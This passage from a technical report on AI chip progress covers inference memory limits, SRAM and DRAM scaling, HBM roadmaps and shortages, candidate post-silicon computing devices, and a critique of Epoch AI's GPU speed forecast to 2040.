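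Real systems reach neither limit. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs and found that the runs achieved about 65% of peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of peak bandwidth, partly because the model does not separately count the time spent sending data between chips. With those values, the crossover for 8,000-token prompts would move from 870 to more than 4,000 users, so memory is the limit far more often than the specifications suggest.

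Software can recover some of the lost speed. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chip doesn't have to read the large model's weights separately for each token. According to Epoch AI, this triples the speed of generating text and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Agents, AI systems that work through many steps on their own, make memory more important again relative to arithmetic. An agent's prompt at each step consists mostly of what it has already read and written, so a system that keeps the cache from earlier steps can skip most of the arithmetic. But these caches are large, and SemiAnalysis reports that operators have to move some of them to ordinary memory or solid-state drives.

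Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran 512 coding sessions at once on eight B300 chips. When the system could use only HBM, 60% of its work on prompts repeated earlier calculations whose results it had discarded. Adding shared solid-state storage increased output 3.7 times without faster arithmetic. WEKA sells such storage, but the result is consistent with the size of the caches.

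A speed figure for an AI chip is useful only alongside the number of users and the length of their conversations. Nexithon Technologies reports that in a test, Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, generated 804 tokens per second for five simultaneous requests, or 161 for each. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each, and the first token often took several seconds to appear.

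### SRAM has almost stopped shrinking

Keeping the weights on the processor chip would avoid most of this traffic. SRAM is fast enough, but it needs six transistors to store one bit, and its cells have barely shrunk since 2020.

| Process | Production | Smallest SRAM cell | Logic density (N5 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | 0.021 µm² | 1.0 |
| N3E | 2023 | 0.021 µm² | 1.6 |
| N2 | 2025 | 0.021 µm² | 1.9 |
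| A14 | 2028 | below 0.017 µm² (reported target) | 2.4 |

TSMC's first N3 process had a slightly smaller cell (0.0199 square micrometres), but N3E returned to the old size. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* gives the A14 target. If TSMC meets it, SRAM will be about 1.24 times as dense in 2028 as in 2020, while logic will be 2.4 times as dense.

The methods that shorten logic cells help SRAM much less, because its designers had already reduced the transistors and wires to the minimum. The two halves of an SRAM cell must also match closely to hold a bit reliably, and random variation makes matching them harder as transistors shrink.

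In N2, a square millimetre of SRAM holds about 38 megabits, including the circuits around the cells. A chip of 800 square millimetres filled entirely with SRAM would store 3.8 gigabytes, so the 50-gigabyte model in the example would need about 13 of them. At $30,000 per wafer and with no defects, the silicon alone would cost about $125 per gigabyte, several times the price of HBM. Some companies accept this cost to serve individual users faster. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) lists one SRAM-based chip, the Groq 3 LPU, as part of Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform.

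### The capacitor in a DRAM cell

HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips. A DRAM cell needs only one transistor and one capacitor, which stores a bit as charge, so it takes up less than a tenth of the area of an SRAM cell. To read it, the chip connects the capacitor to a long wire and measures how much the wire's voltage changes:

change = (supply voltage / 2) × cell capacitance / (cell capacitance + wire capacitance)

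With a 1-volt supply, a cell capacitance of 8 femtofarads and a wire capacitance of 24 femtofarads, reading the cell changes the wire's voltage by 125 millivolts. Halving the cell's capacitance reduces the change to 71 millivolts, which is harder to distinguish from noise.

Smaller cells therefore need nearly as much capacitance as larger ones. Capacitance is proportional to the area of the capacitor's walls divided by the thickness of its insulator. A capacitor half as wide has to be twice as tall to keep the same wall area, and today's capacitors are already dozens of times taller than they are wide. A thinner insulator would also increase capacitance, but electrons tunnel through it. The cell in the example stores about 25,000 electrons, and the chip usually refreshes it every 64 milliseconds. If the cell can lose a fifth of its electrons between refreshes, only one can escape every 13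 microseconds on average.

SemiAnalysis calculated in its 2024 article *The Memory Wall* that DRAM density had only doubled in the preceding decade, whereas in DRAM's best years it grew a hundredfold per decade. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to stand the transistor upright beneath the capacitor, which would reduce a cell's area by a third and fit 1.5 times as many bits into the same space, but manufacturers can make this change only once.

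After that, memory makers hope to build 3D DRAM, in which the capacitors lie on their sides in many layers. HBM also has layers, but each is a chip that has gone through the whole manufacturing process. In 3D DRAM, the factory would etch many layers together, which could make each bit cheaper. Flash memory went through the same change in the 2010s and now has hundreds of layers. DRAM is harder because a capacitor on its side takes up much more area than an upright one, so it takes dozens of layers to make up for the difference.

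SK Hynix reported in 2024 that 56% of the cells in a five-layer 3D DRAM prototype worked. In 2025 Imec and Ghent University grew 120 pairs of silicon and silicon-germanium layers on a full-sized wafer, but did not build memory cells in them. Samsung has aimed for 3D DRAM in the early 2030s. Any delay would push that date back, so 3D DRAM could make AI memory much cheaper only in the last years before 2040.

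### Successive generations of HBM

HBM now transfers more data per second, although its memory cells are no faster. Manufacturers connect each stack to the processor with more wires, send signals through them at higher speed and read more parts of the memory at once. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation of GPUs, while the time to fetch a single item "has not improved at all".

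The values from HBM5 onwards come from a roadmap that a laboratory at KAIST, a South Korean university, published in 2025. They are research targets, and no manufacturer has promised them.

| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack | Largest capacity per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 0.26 TB/s | 8 GB |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 0.8 TB/s | 24 GB |
| HBM3E | 2024 | 1.2 TB/s | 36 GB |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2 TB/s | 48 GB |
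| HBM5 | 2029 | 4 TB/s | 80 GB |
| HBM6 | 2032 | 8 TB/s | 120 GB |
| HBM7 | 2035 | 24 TB/s | 192 GB |
| HBM8 | 2038 | 64 TB/s | 240 GB |

Bandwidth per stack doubled about every 3.3 years from HBM2 to HBM4. The roadmap projects that it will double every 2.4 years from now on, and that capacity will double every five years.

The plans for the late 2030s look too optimistic about energy use. KAIST puts the power of an HBM4 stack at 75 watts and an HBM8 stack at 180, but bandwidth would grow much faster than power, so the energy per bit would have to fall from 4.7 picojoules to 0.35. The targets for links across an interposer are 0.25 to 0.5 picojoules per bit, which would leave little or nothing for reading the memory cells. Placing the memory on top of the processor would shorten the links but make cooling harder.

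Buyers can also get more bandwidth by paying for more stacks. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study, found that the bandwidth of AI chips doubled every 4.1 years while their arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3. The gap has since narrowed. From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth rose 6.6-fold in four years and 8-bit arithmetic speed rose 8.8-fold. Nvidia increased the number of working stacks from five to eight, so part of the bandwidth gain came from more silicon.

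More memory can be worth its price. SemiAnalysis compared racks of GB300 and GB200 chips running the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The GB300 costs 20% more per chip to own but has 50% more memory, and at medium speeds per user it delivered 2.31 times as much performance per dollar. SemiAnalysis attributes this to the extra memory, which left room for a more efficient way of dividing the work. The GB300 also has 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed, but that alone could not have produced the gain.

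### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI has tried to combine these effects in a single measure of inference, the work of running finished models. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and chip-to-chip links as well as by FLOP/s. Its index estimates how much of a fixed agent workload each chip could serve, in GB300 equivalents. Faster arithmetic therefore raises a chip's score only if arithmetic was limiting its performance.

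The index's results differ greatly from a comparison of peak speeds. According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agents on the index, but performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. The links between chips also affect capacity. GB300s, which work in groups of 72, have 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s, which have the same silicon but work in groups of eight.

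A simple calculation shows how memory can produce such a large difference. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes, and a conversation of 128,000 tokens adds about 4.2. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, which leaves room for 33 conversations. The chips must read all of this once to give each user one more token. That takes 24 milliseconds, so each user gets 42 tokens per second. At the same speed per user, a rack of 72 GB300s could serve about 3,100 conversations. That is 44 per chip instead of four, a tenfold gain, although each chip has only 2.4 times the bandwidth. The gain is larger because the H100s spend most of their time reading weights for a few users, while each read of the weights on the rack serves thousands.

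Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to all AI chips sold. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes largely from newer chips replacing the H100 as the typical product.

By the index, each FLOP/s in a GB300 is worth ten in an H100. If these were the only two chips in the world and GB300s' share of arithmetic capacity rose from 40% to 80%, agent capacity would grow 1.8 times as fast as arithmetic capacity, which is about the difference Li found. Raising the share from 80% to 100% would add only another factor of 1.2. Epoch AI therefore expects growth to slow, although better memory in new chips could start another such change.

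Nvidia's own measurements also show gains much larger than the increase in peak speed. Koparkar reports up to 15 times as much agent output per megawatt for the GB300 as for the H100's generation, and up to 30 times as much for Vera Rubin as for the GB300. These are best cases, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the Rubin results. Rubin has less than three times the GB300's bandwidth, so the thirtyfold gain probably applies only at speeds per user that the GB300 can barely reach.

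Forecasts that count only FLOP/s can therefore be wrong in either direction. They understated the recent growth in capacity for agents, but would overstate future growth if memory returned to its older, slower trend. In that case, arithmetic speed per chip would rise 68-fold over 14 years, but bandwidth only 11-fold. Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales* converts all chips into H100 equivalents by their peak 8-bit speed and calls this "an imperfect proxy". The proxy works better for training, which processes many tokens at once and so needs more arithmetic per byte moved.

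*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth and capacity varies substantially with the agent's task, the model and the software. No single correction would therefore suit every use. A forecast for agents needs separate growth rates for arithmetic, bandwidth, memory capacity and links, as well as a stated conversation length.

### The memory shortage

Memory supply can also limit how many accelerators companies can build. Epoch AI describes HBM as perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. A Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand the most significant in 25 years in the industry.

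Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM3E takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, because the chips need space for vertical connections and some stacks fail during assembly. If a manufacturer moves 20% of its wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, its output of ordinary DRAM falls by 20% and its total memory output by 13%. Makers of phones, cars and game consoles then have to compete for a smaller supply of ordinary DRAM.

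In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had sold its entire output for 2026. Micron announced in December that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. In February 2026 TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 90 to 95% that quarter. Higher prices make ordinary DRAM more profitable, so AI companies have to pay more to keep manufacturers producing HBM.

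South Korean media reported in late 2025 that SK Hynix would charge Nvidia about $560 for a stack of HBM4, over 50% more than for HBM3E. A typical stack of either kind holds 36 gigabytes, so the price per gigabyte also rose by over 50%. Bandwidth more than doubled, so the price per unit of bandwidth fell. Eight stacks, enough for one Rubin GPU, would cost about $4,500.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce and that HBM accounts for nearly half of this, or $2,900. But the chip sells for $30,000 to $40,000, so memory makes up less than a tenth of the price. If HBM doubled in price and Nvidia passed on only the additional cost, buyers would pay about 8% more. If Nvidia kept its percentage margin, they would pay 45% more.

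Some companies hope to use existing memory better by sharing it. *Memory bottlenecks in AI* (Anthony, 2026) describes a box with 16 terabytes of HBM and ordinary DRAM that processors in several racks can reach through optical links. An executive at Marvell, which makes the links, says memory traffic accounts for over 80% of the data on the networks that join GPUs into groups. Sharing could reduce duplicate copies of data, but it does not produce more memory chips. New DRAM factories take years to build, and the first of Micron's new ones in Idaho was not due to produce wafers until 2027.

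## Possible replacements for silicon transistors and digital arithmetic

Larger packages and faster memory do not change the basic switch, a silicon transistor that works with zeros and ones. Some researchers want to keep digital logic but make the transistor's channel from another material. Others want to do the arithmetic of neural networks with analogue currents, light, superconductors or random noise. Most results so far come from very small circuits or simulations, and new devices have usually taken decades to get from the laboratory to the factory.

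### Channels three atoms thick

Two-dimensional semiconductors are crystals that form extremely thin sheets. The best-studied one, molybdenum disulphide, consists of a layer of molybdenum atoms between two layers of sulphur and is about 0.7 nanometres thick. It suits n-type transistors, and tungsten diselenide suits p-type ones. Unlike very thin silicon, these sheets have smooth surfaces without loose chemical bonds, so they conduct well even at this thickness.

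In simulations by Xi and colleagues, a single layer of molybdenum disulphide carried enough current for logic down to a gate length of about 4 nanometres, while a silicon sheet 4.5 nanometres thick did so only down to about 12 nanometres. But the shorter gate doesn't bring the transistors closer together, because contacts keep the gate pitch at 36 nanometres for both materials. On a silicon channel, the factory grows extra silicon at each end to connect it to the metal. It cannot easily do this on a single layer, so it has to etch a trench at least 10 nanometres wide and leave the sheets sticking out 3 nanometres into the metal on each side. That adds up to 16 nanometres, as much as a silicon contact needs.

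The team then designed stacked transistors (CFETs) for A2, a generation that Imec does not expect before 2041. Each cell is 42 nanometres high and takes up about 1,500 square nanometres per gate pitch, a quarter of Imec's value for N2. The circuit only had to match the speed of one made in N2. The simulations assumed a contact resistance of 42 ohm-micrometres, about the lowest that any laboratory has published for these materials.

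| Design | Channel width | Total capacitance ÷ channel capacitance | Speed (target = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic CFET | 7 nm | 6 | below 50% |
| Separate gaps between upper and lower gates | 13 nm | 4 | 70–80% |
| Insulating wall beside the gates | 17 nm | 3 | roughly 75–90% |
| Metal touches only the sheet's edge | 25 nm | 2–2.5 | 90% |

Contact resistance is high because manufacturers cannot improve conduction as they do in silicon, by shooting impurity atoms into the source and drain. This would destroy a single-layer sheet. At 42 ohm-micrometres, each contact to a sheet 7 nanometres wide has a resistance of 6,000 ohms. The two most advanced designs reach the target only if contact resistance is close to zero, and the one with edge contacts may be impossible to manufacture.

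Capacitance cancels the rest of the gain. Most of the capacitance comes from the gate metal and the wiring around the transistor, which hardly shrink when the channel gets narrower. Widening the channel from 7 to 25 nanometres multiplies the potential current by 3.6 but does not quite double the total capacitance. Xi and colleagues therefore blame the layout for this more than the material. They suggest replacing the gate that surrounds the channel, which is used mainly because silicon needs it, with a gate on two sides, since that already controls such a thin sheet almost perfectly.

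Two-dimensional materials have one advantage in manufacturing. Silicon transistors need steps above 800 °C, which would destroy finished wiring, whereas two-dimensional ones might need no more than 400 °C. A factory could therefore build the upper transistors and their wiring, flip the wafer once and build the lower transistors, while a silicon CFET made in separate layers needs two flips.

### Progress with two-dimensional processors

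In June 2026 Imec, ASML and TSMC presented n-type and p-type transistors with two-dimensional channels on the same 300-millimetre wafer, at a gate pitch of 50 nanometres. Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* (2026) reports that 94% of the transistors worked and that the shortest channels were 28 nanometres long. The pitch is the same as in Intel's 18A, but the transistors were 256 to 650 nanometres wide, at least ten times as wide as in the A2 designs. Their channels were also too long to show an advantage, since two-dimensional materials should outperform silicon only below about 20 nanometres. If each transistor has a 94% chance of working, only about one in 500 circuits with 100 transistors would work.

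Researchers have built complete processors with much larger transistors. Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues (2026), in *Chips in the Flatland*, describe the main ones:

| Processor | Transistors | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Molybdenum disulphide, 2017 | 115 | four instructions on single bits, at an estimated 2–20 kHz |
| RV32-WUJI, 2025 | about 5,900 | standard 32-bit instructions, one bit at a time |
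| Paired n-type and p-type transistors | about 2,000 | a single instruction, at very low power |

WUJI runs at 1 kilohertz and needs 32 cycles to add two 32-bit numbers, so it does about 31 additions per second. Test circuits are much faster. A loop of three stacked switches reached 91.5 megahertz, or 1.8 nanoseconds per switch, compared with a few picoseconds for modern silicon.

The number of transistors on two-dimensional chips grew 51-fold in eight years, doubling about every 17 months. At that pace, a two-dimensional chip would have as many transistors as Nvidia's H100 in the late 2050s. Factories could speed this up considerably, because they have far better equipment than university laboratories, but they would first have to make the transistors more uniform. Trakarnvanich and colleagues propose comparing two-dimensional transistors with silicon ones at gate lengths below 10 nanometres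 on five measures, including current, contact resistance and variation between devices. To count as superior, two-dimensional transistors would have to match or beat silicon on three of the five at once, which nobody has yet shown.

A Shanghai start-up founded by one of WUJI's developers expects to move much faster. *Shanghai readies launch of innovative 2D chip* (Zhou, 2026) reported in January that the company was aiming for the equivalent of a 90-nanometre silicon process in 2026, 28 nanometres in 2027 and 5 or 3 nanometres in 2028. By July the 5-nanometre target had moved to 2029, according to *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips* (Jiang, 2026). The company had just opened a pilot line, and *没有EUV也能造5nm！国产二维半导体产线投产* (快科技, 2026) reports that its first design kit is for a 500-nanometre process. Silicon manufacturers took about 26 years to get from 500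 to 5 nanometres. The start-up hopes to do without EUV machines, which China cannot buy, but a thin channel does not make the fine wires of a dense chip any easier to print.

Memory may be an easier first use for two-dimensional transistors. They leak so little that experimental DRAM cells made with them held their charge for 0.25 to 1.3 seconds, while ordinary DRAM is refreshed every 64 milliseconds. Because these transistors can be made at low temperatures, a factory could also add them on top of a finished silicon chip or on its back, where they can be larger and slower than the logic transistors.

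### Carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder, typically one to two nanometres across. Electrons pass through it with very little scattering, so a transistor made from nanotubes could switch quickly at a low voltage. In 2019 researchers at MIT built a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. In 2024 a team at Peking University made a small AI chip with 3,000 nanotube transistors. It recognised handwritten digits with 88% accuracy, using 2-bit numbers.

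The main difficulty is purity. About a third of nanotubes conduct like metals when they form, and a transistor containing one cannot switch off properly. If 99.99% of the tubes are semiconducting and each transistor has ten, one transistor in a thousand is faulty, or 80 million on a chip with as many transistors as the H100. The MIT team reduced the damage by choosing combinations of logic gates that tolerate metallic tubes, which worked for its small processor. A large chip would also need billions of parallel, evenly spaced tubes.

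### Analogue arithmetic inside the memory

The other approaches change how a chip calculates. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sets a target of making AI 1,000 times as efficient within ten years, which would require efficiency to double every year. It lists analogue, photonic and in-memory computing among the ways to get there. At the recent 8-bit trend of 28% a year, efficiency would rise only 12-fold in that time, so better models and new hardware would have to provide a further 85-fold improvement. Quantum computers would not help with ordinary AI arithmetic, because loading billions of weights into quantum states and measuring all the results would cancel out the gain.

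Analogue in-memory computing stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, and applies the inputs as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage, and the currents of all cells on a shared wire add up:

current in column j = Σ (conductance of cell ij × voltage of row i)

An array of 256 by 256 cells thus does 65,536 multiplications at once without moving any weights.

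The rest of the system is digital, so an analogue chip has to convert every input to a voltage and every output current back to a number. An exact sum of 256 products of 8-bit numbers has up to 24 bits, of which a typical converter keeps about 8. Each extra bit of precision requires half the noise. The random voltage on a capacitor is proportional to 1/√capacitance, so halving it takes four times the capacitance and four times the energy. Analogue circuits therefore compete best at low precision, where digital chips have also improved most.

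In 2023 IBM used five analogue chips to hold the 45 million weights of a speech recognition model. They performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, although some digital steps ran elsewhere. Nvidia's Rubin performs 7.6 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, including the power for its memory. A language model with a trillion weights would need about 110,000 of IBM's chips. The cache of a conversation is also hard to store in analogue cells, because it changes with every token and many kinds of cell are slow to rewrite or wear out. In 2025 a team led by researchers at the German research centre Jülich proposed cells that avoid this. It estimated that they could cut the energy for attention by a factor of up to about 10,000 compared with a GPU, but it based this on simulations of a model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019.

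The newest result is a chip from the Chinese company Anatrix that solves matrix equations. It represents the equation as a circuit and reads the answer when the voltages settle, in under 100 nanoseconds. According to company figures in Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026), the method cut the computation needed to update the parameters of two AI models by 92% and 56%. If those updates account for a tenth of the computation used in training, even the larger cut reduces the total by only about 9%.

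Large speed-ups can also come from testing a chip on an unusual task. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) describes an in-memory chip that models brain structures. Nobody uses such models to generate text, and the GPU in the comparison was an A100, which dates from 2020.

The American start-up EnCharge AI uses capacitors instead of adjustable conductances, since factories can make capacitors very uniform. In 2025 it announced a laptop chip with a speed of 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts, or about three times as many operations per joule as Rubin at 8 bits. Laptops and phones suit the method better than data centres do, because their models are small and change less often.

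### Calculating with light

A photonic processor encodes a number in the brightness of a light beam and multiplies it by dimming the beam. A detector then adds several beams together by converting them into a single electric current. The light passes through the chip in a fraction of a nanosecond and loses little energy, but the lasers, modulators, detectors and converters all need power.

The American company Lightmatter published the most complete test in *Nature* in April 2025. Its processor combined six chips in one package and ran the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games, with accuracy close to that of ordinary digital chips. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100. Unlike the H100, Lightmatter's processor uses a number format in which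 groups of numbers share a scale factor.

In the same year, Microsoft reported an optical computer that classifies small images and solves optimisation problems. The company projects 500 trillion operations per joule for a future version, about 65 times Rubin's 8-bit figure, but the machine it tested handled only a few thousand weights.

Optical components are also much larger than transistors. A ring-shaped modulator about 10 micrometres wide covers 100 square micrometres. At Imec's dimensions for N2, some 30,000 transistors fit into that area, enough for about a hundred 4-bit multipliers. Because a photonic chip has few multipliers, it has to run them very fast, which makes the converters less efficient. Lightmatter's main products today are optical links between chips, where light is an alternative to long wires rather than to transistors.

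### Superconducting circuits

Some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are very cold. A Josephson junction consists of two such superconductors with a thin barrier between them. When the current exceeds a critical value, the junction emits a voltage pulse of a fixed size, which can represent a bit. The energy per pulse is about

critical current × h/2e = 10⁻⁴ A × 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ V·s ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ J

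where h is Planck's constant and e the electron's charge. One cycle of Imec's simulated CFET circuit takes over a hundred times as much.

Cooling cancels this advantage. The circuits usually run at about 4 kelvin, and thermodynamics requires at least (300 − 4)/4 = 74 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at that temperature. Large helium refrigerators use about 250 joules. With cooling included, a pulse uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, twice as much as one cycle of the silicon circuit.

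Superconductors are more promising for long connections. Charging and discharging a one-millimetre wire on a silicon chip takes about 10⁻¹³ joules at 0.7 volts. A superconducting line can carry a pulse over that distance with a small fraction of this energy, even counting the energy used for cooling. But the weights would also have to be kept cold, because fetching them from ordinary memory would take as much energy as it does now, and superconducting memory takes up far more space than DRAM.

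Imec and the start-up Snowcap Compute are working on superconducting processors for AI. Snowcap said in 2025 that it expected its processors to deliver 25 times the performance per watt of current chips, even after accounting for the energy used for cooling. The evidence for superconducting AI processors still comes mostly from simulations.

### Reversible logic

Reversible logic tries to recover the energy that conventional circuits turn into heat, and in principle it could go below Landauer's limit. If the supply voltage rises slowly over a time T, the loss in a full cycle of charging and discharging is about

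2 × (RC/T) × CV²

where R is the resistance and C the capacitance. With T equal to 20 times RC, the circuit loses 10% of the CV² that a conventional one would. It has to return the other 90% to a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth like a pendulum, and the resonator has losses of its own.

The start-up Vaire Computing reported a net energy saving of about 30% for an adder on a test chip in 2025, but an adder does only a small part of an AI task. Because the circuits switch slowly, a chip needs more of them to do the same work per second. It must also store intermediate results until it can undo the steps that produced them. A buyer would therefore pay for much more silicon to save electricity. An accelerator costs far more than the electricity it uses, so the method makes economic sense only if chips become much cheaper or power becomes very scarce.

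### Spikes and random bits

Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells, which send short signals only when something changes. They save arithmetic and data traffic by skipping inactive cells. In 2025 researchers adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Intel's Loihi 2 chip. They reported that it ran up to three times as fast as comparable language models on a small Nvidia processor for robots and other devices, and used half the energy. They had to choose a model that avoids most matrix multiplications, the operation GPUs do best. Standard language models, in which nearly every number changes at every step, would gain much less.

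Probabilistic chips use the noise in transistors to produce random bits, and circuits set how often each bit is 1. This suits models that generate images by drawing random samples. In October 2025 the start-up Extropic estimated that its design could match a GPU on a test with tiny black-and-white pictures of clothes, using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The estimate relies on simulations of a larger chip than the company had built. To use such a chip for language, developers would need a new kind of model that works as well as current ones.

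### How long new devices take to reach factories

Three technologies that the industry did adopt give a sense of the delay.

| Technology | First demonstration | Version close to the product | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinFET | 1989, Hitachi | 1998, Berkeley | 2011, Intel |
| EUV lithography | 1986, NTT | 2006, ASML's prototype machines | 2019, TSMC |
| Nanosheet transistor | 1988, Toshiba (gate around a silicon pillar) | 2017, IBM | 2022, Samsung |

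Earlier transistor technologies reached production 22 to 34 years after their first demonstration, and 5 to 13 years after a version that resembled the product. The first transistor with a single layer of molybdenum disulphide dates from 2011, so at the same pace production would start between 2033 and 2045. If the wafer that Imec and its partners showed in 2026 counts as close to a product, production would start between 2031 and 2039. That is probably too early, because IBM's nanosheets already worked well at the comparable stage in 2017, while two-dimensional transistors still perform worse than silicon ones.

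These precedents also leave out the failures. Nanotube transistors first worked in 1998 but are still not used in advanced processors 28 years later. IBM gave up its large superconducting computer programme in 1983.

Manufacturers have little reason to hurry to replace silicon as long as it keeps improving. IBM expects its stacked silicon transistors to allow at least another decade of scaling (Chen, 2026, *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform*). AI could speed up design and the search for materials, but manufacturers also learn by making wafers and measuring them. One team worked through about 130 batches to produce a two-dimensional processor with 120 transistors.

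Devices that existing factories can make take less time to introduce. Anatrix went from published research to a chip in about a year, using mature manufacturing processes. For analogue and neuromorphic chips, the slow part is writing software and persuading developers to adapt their models.

### What could matter before 2040

The energy used to move data limits how much any new kind of arithmetic can improve efficiency. Even a photonic processor that used no energy for arithmetic would be slightly less than twice as efficient as the accelerator that Dally analysed if it fetched data in the same way. In-memory computing has more potential because it can reduce the energy used for both arithmetic and data movement.

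| Candidate | Condition for a large effect on AI by 2040 | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue in-memory computing | Cells dense enough for large models, accuracy at 4 to 8 bits | Plausible in small devices, uncertain in data centres |
| Two-dimensional materials in memory or on the back of chips | Uniform layers on full-sized wafers | Plausible in the late 2030s |
| Two-dimensional or nanotube logic | Much better contacts or purity, and an early end to silicon's progress | Unlikely |
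| Photonic arithmetic | Far cheaper conversion between light and electronics | Unlikely, though optical links are already arriving |
| Superconducting logic | Dense memory that works in the cold | Unlikely |
| Reversible logic | Electricity much scarcer than chips | Unlikely |
| Neuromorphic or probabilistic chips | Leading AI models that suit them | Depends on AI research more than on chips |

A change in AI models could quickly overturn this order, as the shift to neural networks did when it turned graphics processors (GPUs) into AI chips. But GPUs were already mass-produced when AI researchers adopted them, and developers could program them with existing tools. None of the candidates in the table has that advantage in data centres today.

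## Forecasts of chip progress to 2040

None of the new devices is likely to change AI data centres much before 2040, so forecasts depend mainly on how long the present technology can keep improving. Some forecasters model its physical limits, and others extend past trends. A newer group asks how much research each gain requires and whether AI could do that research. Their forecasts range from a standstill in the early 2030s to accelerating progress.

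### A GPU model with a size limit

Epoch AI built its forecast of GPU speed on 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. From 21 candidate features it kept two: the number of cores, the small processors that work in parallel on a GPU, and the process size, which is the number in the node's name. It fitted this formula to their 32-bit speed:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nanometres)

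Doubling the cores makes a GPU 1.9 times as fast, and halving the process size makes it 1.3 times as fast. In the data, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and the process size halved every 4.8 years.

The model extends both trends until they reach a limit. It draws the minimum process size at random, usually between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The lower value is the width of the channel in an experimental transistor from 2020. Once process size stops falling, designers can add cores only by building each from fewer transistors. The lowest number of transistors per core was 600,000 for any GPU in the data and about 2.4 million for a GPU used for AI, and the model places the limit around that range. In 1,000 simulated futures, the median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. Speed levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

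Epoch AI converts this into 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar over three years of use, which appears to be a mistake. Three years is about 95 million seconds, so that is how many operations a whole GPU would perform. A $1,000 GPU would provide a thousandth as many per dollar.

Nvidia's fastest GPUs reached the lower end of the predicted range in 2025. The table compares the formula's predictions with Nvidia's published 32-bit speeds, in trillions of operations per second.

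| GPU | Cores | Process | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 16,896 | 5 nm family | 47 | 67 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 21,760 | 5 nm family | 60 | 105 |
| Rubin (2026) | 28,672 | 3 nm | 94 | 130 |

The formula's estimates are too low for these chips because their clock frequencies are higher than those of older GPUs. Each core can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so peak speed is twice the number of cores times the clock frequency. For a given number of cores, a smaller process can raise peak speed only by raising the frequency. In the model, going from 3 to 0.7 nanometres would make a GPU 1.8 times as fast, which would mean raising Rubin's clock frequency from 2.3 to about 4 gigahertz. The industry's 2020 roadmap, however, forecast that clock frequencies would fall after 2025.

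The other source of growth has reversed. Rubin has almost 12 million transistors per core, compared with 4.7 million in the H100, because Nvidia used most of the additional transistors for matrix units (tensor cores), which Epoch AI left out. From the H100 to Rubin, 32-bit speed only doubled, and the whole gain came from adding a second logic chip. Over the same four years, 8-bit speed rose 8.8-fold. Rubin now performs about 270 times as many 4-bit operations per second as 32-bit operations of the kind the model counts. Even if 32-bit speed levels off when the model predicts, AI performance could keep growing.

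Epoch AI also treats node names as lengths, on the grounds that process size had closely tracked the smallest dimension of real transistors, although it had few data points for GPUs with FinFETs. This causes errors in both directions. If names were lengths, going from 2 to 0.7 nanometres would make logic eight times as dense, but Imec plans only a 1.9-fold increase from N2 to A7. All shrinking in the model also ends at 0.7 nanometres or earlier, while Imec plans a "0.3 nm" generation for 2038 with 3.25 times the density of N2.

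The forecast leaves out stacked chips and assumes that GPUs stay roughly the same size. Epoch AI replies that bigger GPUs would not improve price-performance, which is largely right, since customers pay for the extra silicon. A more serious weakness is that the method gives contradictory results. When Epoch AI applied it to typical GPUs instead of the fastest ones, their predicted speed levelled off at 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would make typical GPUs faster than the best. Epoch AI puts more trust in the forecast for the fastest GPUs, but the contradiction shows that the limit depends strongly on which past growth rate one extends.

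### Estimates of how much room is left

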